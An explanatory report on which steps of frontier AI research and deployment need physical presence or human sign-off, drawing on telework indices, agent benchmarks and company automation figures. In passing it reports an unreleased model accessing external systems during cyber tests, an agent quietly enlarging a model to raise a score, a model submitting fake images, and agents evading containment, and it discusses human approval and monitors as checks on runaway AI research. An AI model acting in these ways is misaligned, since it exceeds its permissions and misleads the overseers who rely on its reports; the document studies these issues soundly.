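# Which steps of AI research and deployment need physical presence or human sign-off

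## The AI development loop and two kinds of human step

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies build these systems in a repeating cycle. They obtain computing capacity, train and test a model on it, deploy the model, and spend the income on capacity for the next one. Much of the work in this development loop happens entirely on computers, and AI agents (AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with software tools) already do a large share of it. Other parts still need technicians to handle equipment on site, or managers, officials or business partners to approve certain steps before they go ahead.

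These human steps limit how fast AI development can go. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that a research process runs only as fast as its slowest stage. A company whose agents finish a week of experiments overnight may still wait days for a committee to approve the next training run, or years for a new power line. These steps also limit how far AI development could run outside human control. Pistillo and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, fear that a company could unknowingly hand its research to agents with unintended goals, and that those agents could then shape their successors. If such agents still need a technician to keep the machines running or a manager to approve a run, people keep some means of stopping them.

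### The loop in nine steps

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad scientific review of general-purpose AI, divides development into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring a deployed system. Computing capacity has to exist before any of those stages can begin, and somebody has to pay for it. Adding funding and computing capacity as steps, and listing experiments and testing separately, gives a loop of nine steps.

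1. Computing capacity: manufacturers make specialized AI chips, and builders put up data centers with the electricity, cooling and network links to run them. The industry calls this processing capacity "compute".
2. Purchase or rental: an AI developer buys compute, rents it from a provider, or builds it together with a partner.
3. Data: developers and data workers collect text, images and other examples, filter out duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a form that a model can learn from.
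4. Experiments: researchers try out ideas at small scale and decide which of them deserve more compute.
5. The main training run, or pre-training: the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. The run occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months.
6. Later training, or post-training: developers refine the model with narrower sets of examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones.
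7. Testing: the developer, sometimes with outside evaluators, measures what the model can do, where it fails and whether its safeguards hold.
8. The release decision: somebody decides whether the model goes into use and who gets it. The users may be the company's own staff, paying customers, or anyone who wants to download the model.
9. Operation: the company runs the model for its users, watches for problems, issues updates and collects the income that helps pay for more compute.

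In practice the steps overlap. Developers usually alternate between later training and testing until the model meets their specifications, and they keep adjusting it after release.

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, describes the financial side of the loop in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026). Compute makes better research possible, better models attract more users, and "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation". By her figures, OpenAI's compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 (the industry often measures data centers by the electricity they draw), while annualized revenue rose from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. The two grew at nearly the same rate, and Friar believes that more compute would have brought in customers even faster. These figures don't show that revenue covered the cost of the compute,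 and in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (July 2026) she lists private capital and commercial partnerships alongside product revenue as sources of support. Each investor or partner is another party who has to agree. The money also has to arrive early, because the company, as Friar describes it, makes compute commitments years in advance.

A developer can use a new model in its own research before releasing it to customers, which the *International AI Safety Report* calls internal deployment. This shortens the loop, because the model speeds up the next round of experiments without first being sold. The developer can use only the compute it already has, but until it needs more, it avoids several of the steps at which outsiders have a say.

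### Presence and sign-off

A step needs physical presence if a person, or a robot standing in for one, must act on objects at a particular place. It needs human sign-off if it must wait for approval from a person with recognized authority. If work proceeds unless somebody objects, people can intervene, but the step does not need sign-off.

The two requirements are independent of each other, so a step can have either, both or neither.

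| | No human sign-off | Human sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| No physical presence | Writing chip-level code | Approving a training run |
| Physical presence | Swapping a failed cable | Connecting a new site to the electricity grid |

Chip-level code means kernels, the small programs that make calculations run fast on AI chips. An agent can write, run, time and revise a kernel entirely on a computer, and nobody has to approve each attempt. Software that serves models to users is similar. According to OpenAI, its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped optimize the company's serving software and cut the cost of serving by 20 percent. OpenAI's technical staff worked on this with the model, but the task didn't require anyone to be in a particular building. A company may still want a human to review the finished code before it goes into a live product. That review would be a separate task, in a different cell of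 the table.

Someone can approve a training run by sending a message from anywhere, but it matters who sends it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Senior leaders then review the documents. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the reviewers include a research head or vice president, the safety lead and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

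Replacing the failed cable, by contrast, takes physical work but normally no new approval, since routine repairs are part of the technician's job. Software can detect the dropped connection, reroute traffic and open a repair ticket, but a technician has to swap the cable. Connecting a new data center to the grid needs both kinds of human step. Crews have to install lines, transformers and switches, the utility has to agree to supply the power, and often a public authority has to issue permits.

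Each of the nine steps contains many tasks, so a single cell per step in this table would be a mistake. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, divides the research part of the loop alone into more than sixty tasks in six categories. One category, "Run", covers watching training runs for trouble, keeping large clusters of machines working, and keeping the service to users stable. A single training run can begin with an executive's approval, continue for days under automatic monitoring, and then need a technician to replace a part. Whether "training" requires a human depends on which task is meant.

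### What "require" can mean

A step may require a person because of physical necessity, a law or contract, or only company policy or habit. These requirements look alike in daily work but differ in who can change them and how fast.

Nobody can waive a physically necessary step, such as replacing a broken cable. Engineers can remove the need for a person by building a robot that does the swap, though developing such robots and installing them across existing sites is likely to take years. Spare connections are quicker to add and let the repair wait, but someone must still visit the site to make it.

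Legislatures, regulators and courts usually take months or years to change a law. A contract can change in an afternoon if every party agrees, but it may not change at all if one refuses. In both cases, the person whose agreement is needed is often outside the AI company, which makes the requirement harder for the company to drop. But laws and contracts don't physically stop people from breaking them, so the main deterrent is the prospect of fines, lawsuits and lost business.

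Company rules are the easiest to change, since the leaders who adopted a rule can usually rewrite it. OpenAI documents its legal duties and its own rules separately. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how its practices line up with emerging legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its *Preparedness Framework* describes the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Under this framework, company leaders, overseen by a board committee, approve or reject the safeguards that an internal advisory group recommends for a new model. OpenAI notes that its own framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law and does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

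Events in August 2026 showed how quickly a company can change its rules. After one of OpenAI's unreleased models accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity tests, the company tightened permissions across its research systems and began rewriting its safety rules, as described in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The September guidelines on safety documentation followed within weeks, and 卜 writes that OpenAI was still putting them in place and expected them to keep changing over the following weeks. These changes all made the rules stricter, but the same leaders could presumably relax a rule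 just as quickly unless a law or contract required it.

A requirement can also move from one of these groups to another. AI companies began publishing safety policies voluntarily in September 2023, and twelve had done so by the time METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California and New York have since passed laws that require frontier developers to have such policies. But the companies still largely write the contents themselves, and the policies METR compared commonly provide for their own revision.

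Habit is weaker still, because a team may drop it without anyone deciding to change a rule. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026) describes an AI agent that ran experiments on the ranking system of a search platform. The team judged every change by a single number, which measured how much the change improved the system's ability to rank better results above worse ones. Because the agent could check that number as well as a person could, the team no longer had to approve each step. But the agent sometimes wrote incorrect code that raised the score, for instance by quietly making the model larger, and the team concluded that the code had to be audited. The finished changes then went through the platform's standard release process. Approval of each step was therefore replaceable, at least for a task with one reliable measure of success, which many research decisions lack.

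Several requirements of different strength can apply to the same step. A release may need approval under a company's own policy, documents required by law, and a partner's consent under a contract. If the company drops its policy, the other two requirements still apply.

### Ability, permission and the purely digital agent

An agent may fail to take a step because it lacks the ability or because it lacks permission. The two are easy to confuse in discussions of automation, where "AI can now do X" may mean either that a model passed a test of X or that a company lets the model do X unsupervised. Pistillo and colleagues count AI research as fully handed over only once agents have both the capability and the authority to do the work, review it and make the decisions.

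An agent can have either the ability or the permission to do a task while lacking the other. A company could authorize an agent to carry out every repair in a data center, but an agent with no physical body couldn't do them. An agent may also be able to send the command that starts a large training run while company policy reserves that decision for an executive. Permission also comes in degrees. An agent allowed to use a hundred times as many chips can test far bigger ideas, even though its skill hasn't changed. This is why Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report how much compute agents can use for experiments at their own discretion.

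A requirement for human sign-off is a weaker limit on a digital system than a need for physical presence, unless something enforces it, because it restricts what the system is allowed to do rather than what it is able to do. An approval rule holds if the agent respects it, or if a technical barrier makes the step impossible without the approver. Neither is certain, and Pistillo and colleagues note that agents with strong hacking skills have already got around restrictions meant to contain them. Approval can also fail without any rule being broken, when the person who signs has formal authority but an agent's recommendation effectively determines the decision.

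A purely digital agent is an AI system that can act only through computers and networks, with no body and no legal standing of its own. The *International AI Safety Report* describes agents that use memory, web browsers and a computer interface to make plans and carry them out, and that already develop software and make purchases online. But without legal standing, such an agent cannot own a data center, hold a permit or bind itself to a contract. When it places an order, it uses the account of a person or company, and that person or company owes the money.

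A purely digital agent can get physical tasks done by asking or paying people to do them, but the tasks still need physical presence, which those people supply. If an agent controls a robot, the robot counts as physical presence and the agent is no longer purely digital. The agents now working inside AI companies are close to purely digital, but staff replace broken parts, pay the electricity bill and sign for new equipment. An agent that runs for months with this support has not shown that it could do so without it.

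## What telework indices measure and what they miss

When COVID-19 closed workplaces in spring 2020, economists built telework indices to estimate how much of the economy could carry on from home. The indices sort occupations by whether a worker can do the whole job at home. Epoch AI has since taken up the same question to estimate how much work AI could take over before capable robots arrive. The indices are a reasonable place to start on physical presence because they cover nearly every US occupation, including those in the AI development loop. But economists designed them to describe people in a pandemic, and a person working from home can do many things that a purely digital agent can't.

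### How Dingel and Neiman classify occupations

*How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) built the best-known index from O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations and the tasks each involves. In O\*NET's surveys, workers describe their working conditions and rate how important various activities are to their job. Most answers can be put on a scale from 1 to 5.

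The method has three steps. Every occupation starts out as one that people can do at home. Dingel and Neiman then check it against fifteen conditions, seven about working conditions and eight about activities, and a single match moves the occupation to the "cannot" group. Finally, they use employment counts from the Bureau of Labor Statistics to turn the list of occupations into a share of jobs. These are six of the fifteen conditions:

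| Subject of the question | Answer that rules out working from home | Cut-off (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Using email | Less than once a month on average | Below 3 |
| Working outdoors | Every day, for most respondents | 4.5 |
| Walking or running | Most of the working time | 3.5 |
| Exposure to disease or infection | At least once a week on average | 4 |
| Handling and moving objects | Very important to the job | 4 |
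| Repairing electronic equipment | Very important to the job | 4 |

An occupation passes that condition if its workers rate the repair of electronic equipment at 3.9 on average, but it fails at 4.1, even if the rest of the job is all desk work.

Dingel and Neiman estimate that people could do 37 percent of US jobs entirely at home. These jobs tend to pay more than others, so they account for 46 percent of wages, assuming hours are the same in all occupations. Dingel and Neiman call their estimate an upper bound because they looked for features that clearly rule out working from home and ignored many that would only make it difficult.

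As a check, they also each scored every occupation 0, 0.5 or 1 by judgment alone, then averaged their two scores. By this method, 32 percent of jobs, accounting for 42 percent of wages, could be done from home, which is fairly close to the survey-based figures. But the two methods give opposite answers for some occupations. Under the survey rule, travel agents and fundraisers can't work from home, while couriers, mail clerks and childcare workers can. Such mistakes partly cancel out in the overall percentage, but they are a reason for caution when looking up a single occupation.

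### How far the 37 percent can move

According to Wiebe (2025), in *How many jobs can be done remotely?*, Dingel and Neiman did not justify the cut-offs behind their 37 percent estimate. Wiebe reran the classification with every cut-off half a point more lenient, which gave 59 percent of jobs, and then half a point stricter, which gave 25 percent. Half a point is a small change on this scale, but failing any one of the fifteen conditions excludes an occupation, so tightening them all at once can exclude many more. The true errors in the cut-offs probably don't all run in the same direction, which would make 25 and 59 percent closer to outer limits than to likely values. Even so, the 37 percent estimate depends substantially on cut-offs that nobody has defended.

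Reclassifying a single large occupation can also shift the total. The survey rule puts 98 percent of the 8.8 million US teachers in the "can work at home" group. Dingel and Neiman thought this sensible while schools were teaching remotely, and calculated that moving teachers to the other group would lower the total by about six percentage points.

*The number of people who can telework is higher than was estimated*, a Bureau of Labor Statistics summary by Hicks (2020), compares the 37 percent with earlier counts of people who did work from home. Its title does not mean that 37 percent is too low. Many more people could work from home than were doing so. In 2018, fewer than a quarter of full-time workers worked at home at all on an average day, and those who did usually spent well under half their hours there.

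*Teleworking and lost work during the pandemic* (Dey, Frazis and colleagues, 2021) compared the classification with what workers did, using questions that the Bureau had added to its monthly labor force survey. In May and June 2020, 57 percent of workers in the occupations that Dingel and Neiman considered suitable for telework said they had teleworked because of the pandemic, against 14 percent in the unsuitable ones. By the last quarter of the year, the figures had fallen to 41 and 8 percent. The index clearly tracks who teleworked, but these figures are weaker evidence that it identifies jobs people can do *entirely* at home, because the survey counted anyone who had teleworked at any time in the previous four weeks.

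Dey and colleagues also tried to improve the list. They added conditions such as kneeling or crouching for much of the day, dropped the one about working with the public, and replaced the email condition with a requirement for regular computer use, sitting and an indoor workplace. This made only a modest difference. The revised list classed teachers as unsuitable for telework, yet 78 percent of them (not counting college teachers) teleworked in May and June. Research indicates that schoolchildren learned less that way. Dey and colleagues concluded that the two labels are better understood as favorable and unfavorable conditions for telework than as a division between possible and impossible. So work that an index classes as on-site may still be done remotely, at lower quality, if the pressure is great enough.

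### Why jobs and tasks give different answers

Automation usually takes over some of an occupation's tasks before others, so Epoch AI repeated the exercise at the level of tasks in an issue of its newsletter. Epoch AI used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to label every task in O\*NET as remote or not. A task counted as remote if a person could do it entirely from home with digital tools, a computer and an internet connection. Epoch AI checked a small random sample by hand and found the labels plausible.

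About 34 percent of tasks were classified as remote, close to the 37 percent figure, but only 13 percent of occupations had all five of their most important tasks in the remote group. The share was 18 percent when only the top three tasks were considered.

Both results can hold at once. Suppose an economy has five occupations with five main tasks each. In one occupation, all five tasks can be done remotely, and in each of the other four, only one can. Nine of the 25 tasks, or 36 percent, can then be done remotely, but only one occupation in five can be done entirely remotely. An AI system limited to remote tasks could contribute to every occupation but take over only one.

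The real figures also show that remote tasks cluster in certain occupations. If they were spread at random, about one occupation in 220 would have five remote tasks out of five (0.34 to the fifth power is roughly 0.0045). The actual share is nearly thirty times as high, so some occupations must consist almost entirely of remote tasks, while many others have few or none.

A large gap remains between Epoch AI's 13 percent and Dingel and Neiman's 37 percent. Epoch AI attributes it to the different purposes of the two studies. In a pandemic, people accepted remote versions of services they would normally want in person, such as a doctor's appointment by video, so a list of jobs that can continue remotely in an emergency will be longer. The survey rule also counts an occupation as remote if its on-site work stays below each cut-off on average, while Epoch AI's test excludes an occupation if even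 one of its top five tasks is on-site. Finally, the 13 percent is a share of occupations, while the 37 percent is a share of jobs, so occupations with more workers count for more.

The task-level count is the more useful of the two for the AI development loop, because a data center that needs an electrician for two hours a month still depends on someone being there in person, no matter how much of its other work is done on screens.

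### Occupations in the AI development loop

Looking up five occupations from the loop shows how the index works. Dingel and Neiman report the share of jobs in each broad occupational group that people can do at home, using both the survey rule and their own judgment. The table gives these shares.

| Occupation | Occupational group | Survey rule | Authors' judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | Computer and mathematical | 100% | 100% |
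| Computer research scientist | Computer and mathematical | 100% | 100% |
| Purchasing manager | Management | 87% | 84% |
| Data center technician, if coded as network support | Computer and mathematical | 100% | 100% |
| Data center technician, if coded as equipment repair | Installation, maintenance and repair | 1% | 0% |
| Electrician | Construction and extraction | 0% | 0% |

Developers, research scientists and electricians are easy to classify because all the occupations within each one's group have the same telework classification. For purchasing managers, the group average doesn't show whether the job can be done remotely. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's *Background on 'Remote Possible' Classifications* classifies individual occupations, though with different criteria. It starts from Dingel and Neiman's results and asks whether a firm would hire somebody in another place,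 long-term, for a role normally based at the firm. It lists purchasing managers as "remote possible", along with software developers and computer research scientists, and acknowledges "a large amount of subjectivity" in the exercise.

Data center technicians are the hardest to classify because the federal occupation codes have no separate entry for them. Their telework rating depends on which occupation a statistician assigns them to. Computer network support specialists are rated as all able to work from home, and the Kansas City list also marks that occupation "remote possible". But if technicians are counted as computer equipment repairers, they fall into a group rated as almost entirely unable to. Each label fits part of the job, since a technician can diagnose a lost connection remotely but has to be on site to replace the cable. An average over the whole occupation can't separate these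 tasks.

The Kansas City list also classifies computer hardware engineers, electrical engineers and construction managers as "not remote possible", which fits with chips and buildings being the most physical part of AI development. Lawyers get the same classification, although Dingel and Neiman's survey rule counts 97 percent of legal jobs as jobs that can be done from home. So do chief executives, although they can approve a training run from anywhere. We therefore can't tell from an occupation's classification whether a particular approval requires anyone to be present.

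The index misses more about the purchasing manager's job. The job needs little physical presence, but much of its value to the company lies in the manager's authority to commit the company's money. None of Dingel and Neiman's fifteen conditions concerns authority, approval or legal responsibility, so the index doesn't measure the need for human sign-off. A job can be fully remote and still consist largely of steps that only an authorized person may take.

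### From a teleworker to a digital agent

The fact that a person can do a job from home does not mean that a digital agent with enough skill could do it alone. Both reach the workplace through a computer and a connection, but the teleworker also has a body, a legal identity and a bank account, and can come in when necessary.

A job that can be done at home can't always be done entirely through a computer. The Kansas City Fed counts craft artists and sculptors among its remote jobs, which is reasonable because a sculptor can work anywhere with enough space, but a purely digital agent can't do that work. Remote jobs in AI research and deployment involve less physical work, but a developer at home may still plug in a security key, restart a frozen machine or sign for a delivery, and hardly anyone would think of these as on-site tasks.

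A more important omission is the worker's option of coming in. Dingel and Neiman's cut-offs are based on what is typical of a job, so they don't capture rare visits. An engineer might work remotely all year except for one day each quarter, when she inspects new equipment at a data center. Her job would score near the top of any telework index. A digital agent could do it until the first inspection, when it would need a person to go. The visits are a minor inconvenience for the engineer, but they limit how long an agent can work alone.

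Identity is easier to overlook because every employee has one. A remote worker can sign an employment contract, pass an identity check, open a bank account, receive a salary and be sued for breaking a promise. An AI agent has no legal standing and has to use somebody else's accounts, and the law of signatures and identity determines who is bound when it does. Colleagues who give a remote worker authority also rely on knowing who the person is and being able to hold them to account.

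Telework indices also miss that remote jobs depend on other people's on-site jobs. Dingel and Neiman warn that the two kinds of work are probably important complements, so one can't directly infer the output of a locked-down economy from the share of jobs that people can do at home. In 2020 software developers could stay at home partly because technicians still went to the data centers. Epoch AI is more optimistic about how far remote work can replace on-site work across the economy, but even easy substitution on average would not help when a failed part stops a particular machine.

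The index can also err in the other direction, by excluding work that software could do. Several of the fifteen conditions describe circumstances that tie a person to a workplace, such as weekly exposure to infection or weekly contact with violent people. Another condition is serving the public, and telephone operators and travel agents are both in the "cannot" group, although much of their work is handling calls and bookings. A telework figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on what a digital agent could do. It shows roughly where physical presence is part of the job, but gives little information about who must approve the work or whether an AI system is good enough to do it.

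### How much remote work agents can do

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures skill directly by testing AI agents on 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include animation, product design, architecture and data analysis. For each one, the agent gets the written brief and the input files that the freelancer supplied, and has to produce the finished work. Human professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, and more than a hundred hours on some.

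Trained evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed scoring rubrics, but found that work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. The evaluators therefore judge each project as a whole.

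Remote workers had already done all of these projects, so every one of them is teleworkable. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent automated 2.5 percent of them, or about six projects. So for nearly all of the projects, the fact that a person could do the work remotely did not mean that an agent could do it at that time.

The record rate has since risen from 2.5 percent to 4.17 percent and then, in July 2026, to 16.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. At that rate, clients would have accepted the best agent's work on roughly one project in six, a more than sixfold increase in about eight months. The projects' physical requirements didn't change in that time, so a telework index would have scored them the same in both years, which makes it a poor way to track automation.

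Better models account for only part of the increase. In the July tests, as 新智元 describes them, a separate critic agent inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project and the other models $50. Any company can set up its agents this way, so the higher scores are valid, but they measure the combined performance of the model, its budget and its critic.

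People still had to do the final judging. In the same round, the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that developed the index with the data company Scale AI, tried replacing its human evaluators with AI ones. The AI evaluators ranked the models in roughly the right order but overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake images of a 3D model, and an evaluator could notice this only by opening the model and looking at its shape. A company that let an AI evaluator accept work like this would approve much that a paying client would reject.

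Even a perfect score on these projects would not show that an agent could do a remote job alone. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require physical labor or interaction with people. The agent never has to find a client, ask what an unclear brief means, negotiate a price or collect the fee. The mix of projects also differs from AI development work. Many involve design and media, and relatively few involve the software, research and writing at which models were already better, so the automation rate may well understate what agents can do inside an AI company.

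Epoch AI has tested models on work closer to AI research, using tasks from its own office. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's general capabilities index. The tasks were all desk work that a person could do from home.

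## Which research tasks AI agents already do

Tests like Epoch AI's show how well agents do the tasks a tester chose. Estimating agents' share of AI research requires a list of all the tasks and some record of who does each one. Epoch AI published such a list in June 2026. OpenAI has since used the list's categories, and Anthropic has used the list's rating scale. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training) and research. Agents are much further along with engineering than with research.

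### Epoch AI's task list and automation levels

O\*NET, the database behind the telework indices, is too coarse to track AI research. Its closest match for a researcher at a frontier company is "computer and information research scientist", an entry with 15 tasks. One of them is to analyze problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI therefore drew up its own list from a literature review and brainstorming. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) summarizes the six categories like this:

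| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployments, outside work |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions |

Epoch AI split a task in two whenever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. People disagree about how soon AI will have "taste", a researcher's sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, so Epoch AI tried to divide tasks that depend on it especially finely. One such task is deciding whether to scale up a post-training recipe that worked in a small test.

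Each task gets an automation level from 0 to 5:

| Level | Name | How far AI does the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | Occasionally handy for lookups, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together |
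| 4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves the output |
| 5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

When a training run needs watching overnight, for example, an agent at level 2 might summarize the measurements for a researcher who stays up to read them. At level 4, the agent would notice a fault, find the cause and prepare a restart for the researcher to approve. At level 5, the agent would restart the run itself and leave a note for the researcher to read in the morning.

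To move from level 4 to level 5, the agent in this example needs permission to restart the run, but it may not need more skill. The scale therefore mixes what an agent can do with what its company lets it do. A task can stay at level 4 because the model makes too many mistakes or because a manager wants to keep approving the results.

Epoch AI's staff assigned the levels on the list using their own judgment. They call the levels quite subjective and hope that others will find better ways to measure automation. Averaging the levels would not measure progress well, because the tasks differ so much in importance. If every project waits for one decision that AI barely helps with, high levels on twenty other tasks won't speed the projects up much. Some tasks may disappear before anyone automates them. For example, researchers write memos to summarize their findings for each other, but AI systems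 may have other ways to share results.

### Anthropic's estimate that AI leads 26 percent of the work

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes measuring how much of a company's AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also published its own results, which the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from below 1 percent in February. Work that Claude leads corresponds to level 4 on Epoch AI's scale. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or higher, and none of the work that Anthropic measured was at level 5.

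To build this index, Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July. It sorted them into 542 groups at different levels of detail, including 378 at the most specific level. Claude investigated how people and AI did each type of task, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned its automation level.

People still supervise and approve the 26 percent, because the definition of level 4 requires it. Roughly two thirds of all the work is at level 3, where people also make the decisions along the way. AI is involved in nearly everything, but the index doesn't show any kind of task that Anthropic's staff have handed over completely.

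The 26 percent figure is uncertain because Claude both does the work and judges how much of it Claude does. AI evaluators were too generous in the Remote Labor Index, and in Hong's tests at Epoch AI, models rated their own output above better work by people. If Claude also overestimates its share, the true figure is lower. But if Anthropic graded both months the same way, a steady bias would not explain the rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, so the rise is better evidence than the 26 percent figure.

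Relying on written records probably also overstates AI's share of tasks, because an agent's work leaves a log, while two researchers who drop an idea over lunch may leave no record. That share also doesn't measure speed, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines separately.

Judging by Anthropic's oversight figures, an agent rarely has to wait for a person while it works. According to IT之家, the company analyzed more than a billion agent decisions from August. An automatic monitor checks actions before the agent carries them out, and stopped about one in 47,000. Another system reviews finished work and marks around 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection, but only the 50 or so most urgent go to human reviewers. Staff may look at an agent's finished product, as level 4 requires, but they could not approve each step that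 led to it.

Outsiders have few ways to check numbers like these. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds that almost all evidence on the automation of AI research comes from patchy, voluntary company releases. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor key metrics like these, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams.

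### OpenAI's measurements of use and success

OpenAI's September 2026 report *Research acceleration* mainly covers how much its researchers use coding agents, which write and run software. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or nearly 25 hours of agent time per eight-hour day. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked.

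However, an hour of agent time is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's time. Some researchers run four or more agents at once, and several agents can fail at the same problem. The 3.1 figure shows that researchers use agents routinely, but not how much useful research the agents produce. OpenAI also counts anyone in its research organization as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

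OpenAI sorted the agents' output into the categories of Epoch AI's list and measured it in tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). All categories grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was already the largest in January, and technical help and the monitoring of runs have since increased noticeably. High-level planning remained a tiny share. This is consistent with people still choosing the direction of research, but tokens are a poor measure of planning because the decision to write a program of thousands of lines may take only one sentence.

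People at OpenAI now help colleagues debug experiments less often. This is better evidence that agents have taken over some tasks, because helping a colleague debug an experiment is a complete task that people used to do. Several teams used to hold office hours where colleagues could bring experiments that didn't work. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding office hours. Posts in a main internal channel for technical questions also declined, and as far as OpenAI knows, people didn't take their questions to another channel staffed by humans.

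The success rates are the closest OpenAI comes to measuring what agents can do alone. The November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, gives estimates for tasks of different lengths, where length means the time that a person would need. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these shares of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

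| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also differ by type of task. Agents succeeded at an estimated 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of tasks in writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. OpenAI itself concluded that "humans are still central to AI development", according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

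The low figure for serving code is consistent with GPT-5.6 Sol having helped make OpenAI's serving software cheaper to run. Technical staff also worked on that project, whereas here an agent succeeds only if it completes the task without human help. An agent that does most of the work but needs a correction counts as a failure, even though it can save an engineer days of work.

The difference between 79 and 25 percent becomes much larger when tasks depend on each other. Suppose a project has five tasks in a row, and an agent has the same, independent chance of success on each. It would finish the project without help about 31 percent of the time at 79 percent per task, and about once in a thousand attempts at 25 percent. Real agents can notice a failure and try again, which improves their odds, but an unnoticed early failure can invalidate all the work that follows.

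In its September report, OpenAI says it used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded in each session, and left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. If unclear outcomes are more common in open-ended work, this favors tasks with a definite result, such as a program that either runs or doesn't. Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents, and they probably choose harder ones as the models improve, so success rates may understate progress. On the other hand, the rates exclude tasks that nobody would trust to an agent.

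According to the classifier, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the six months before the September report. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

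### Ratings from the team behind a small model

*ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a Chinese model with about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The team that built it, at the Zhongguancun Academy and the Zhongguancun Institute of Artificial Intelligence, also rated how independently its agents worked. The model is far smaller than a frontier system, but the team trained it from scratch and so went through most of the steps that a large company does. Each researcher directed groups of agents, which used a shared collection of tested scripts, instructions and debugging notes.

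Nine core contributors assessed how this way of working had gone. They rated experimentation, monitoring and deployment as more autonomous, and found that designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms depended more on human judgment and direction. The team used its own scale, so its scores can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's levels or Anthropic's 26 percent. Nine people rating their own project is also a small sample, but they directed the work themselves, and the order of the tasks is more informative than the exact scores.

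The *ZGCM-1* team's choice of attention design helps to explain this order. Attention is the part of a model that relates each word to the others in a text. Applying it to the whole text in every layer is slow when the text is long, so the team considered designs in which most layers are local, relating each word only to nearby words, and the rest are global. They trained several versions on the same amount of data and compared speed and error. They chose the version with five local layers for each global one, which was the fastest at 9,566 tokens per second per chip. A version with three local layers for each global one had a slightly lower error (1.92 against 1.93) but was slower.

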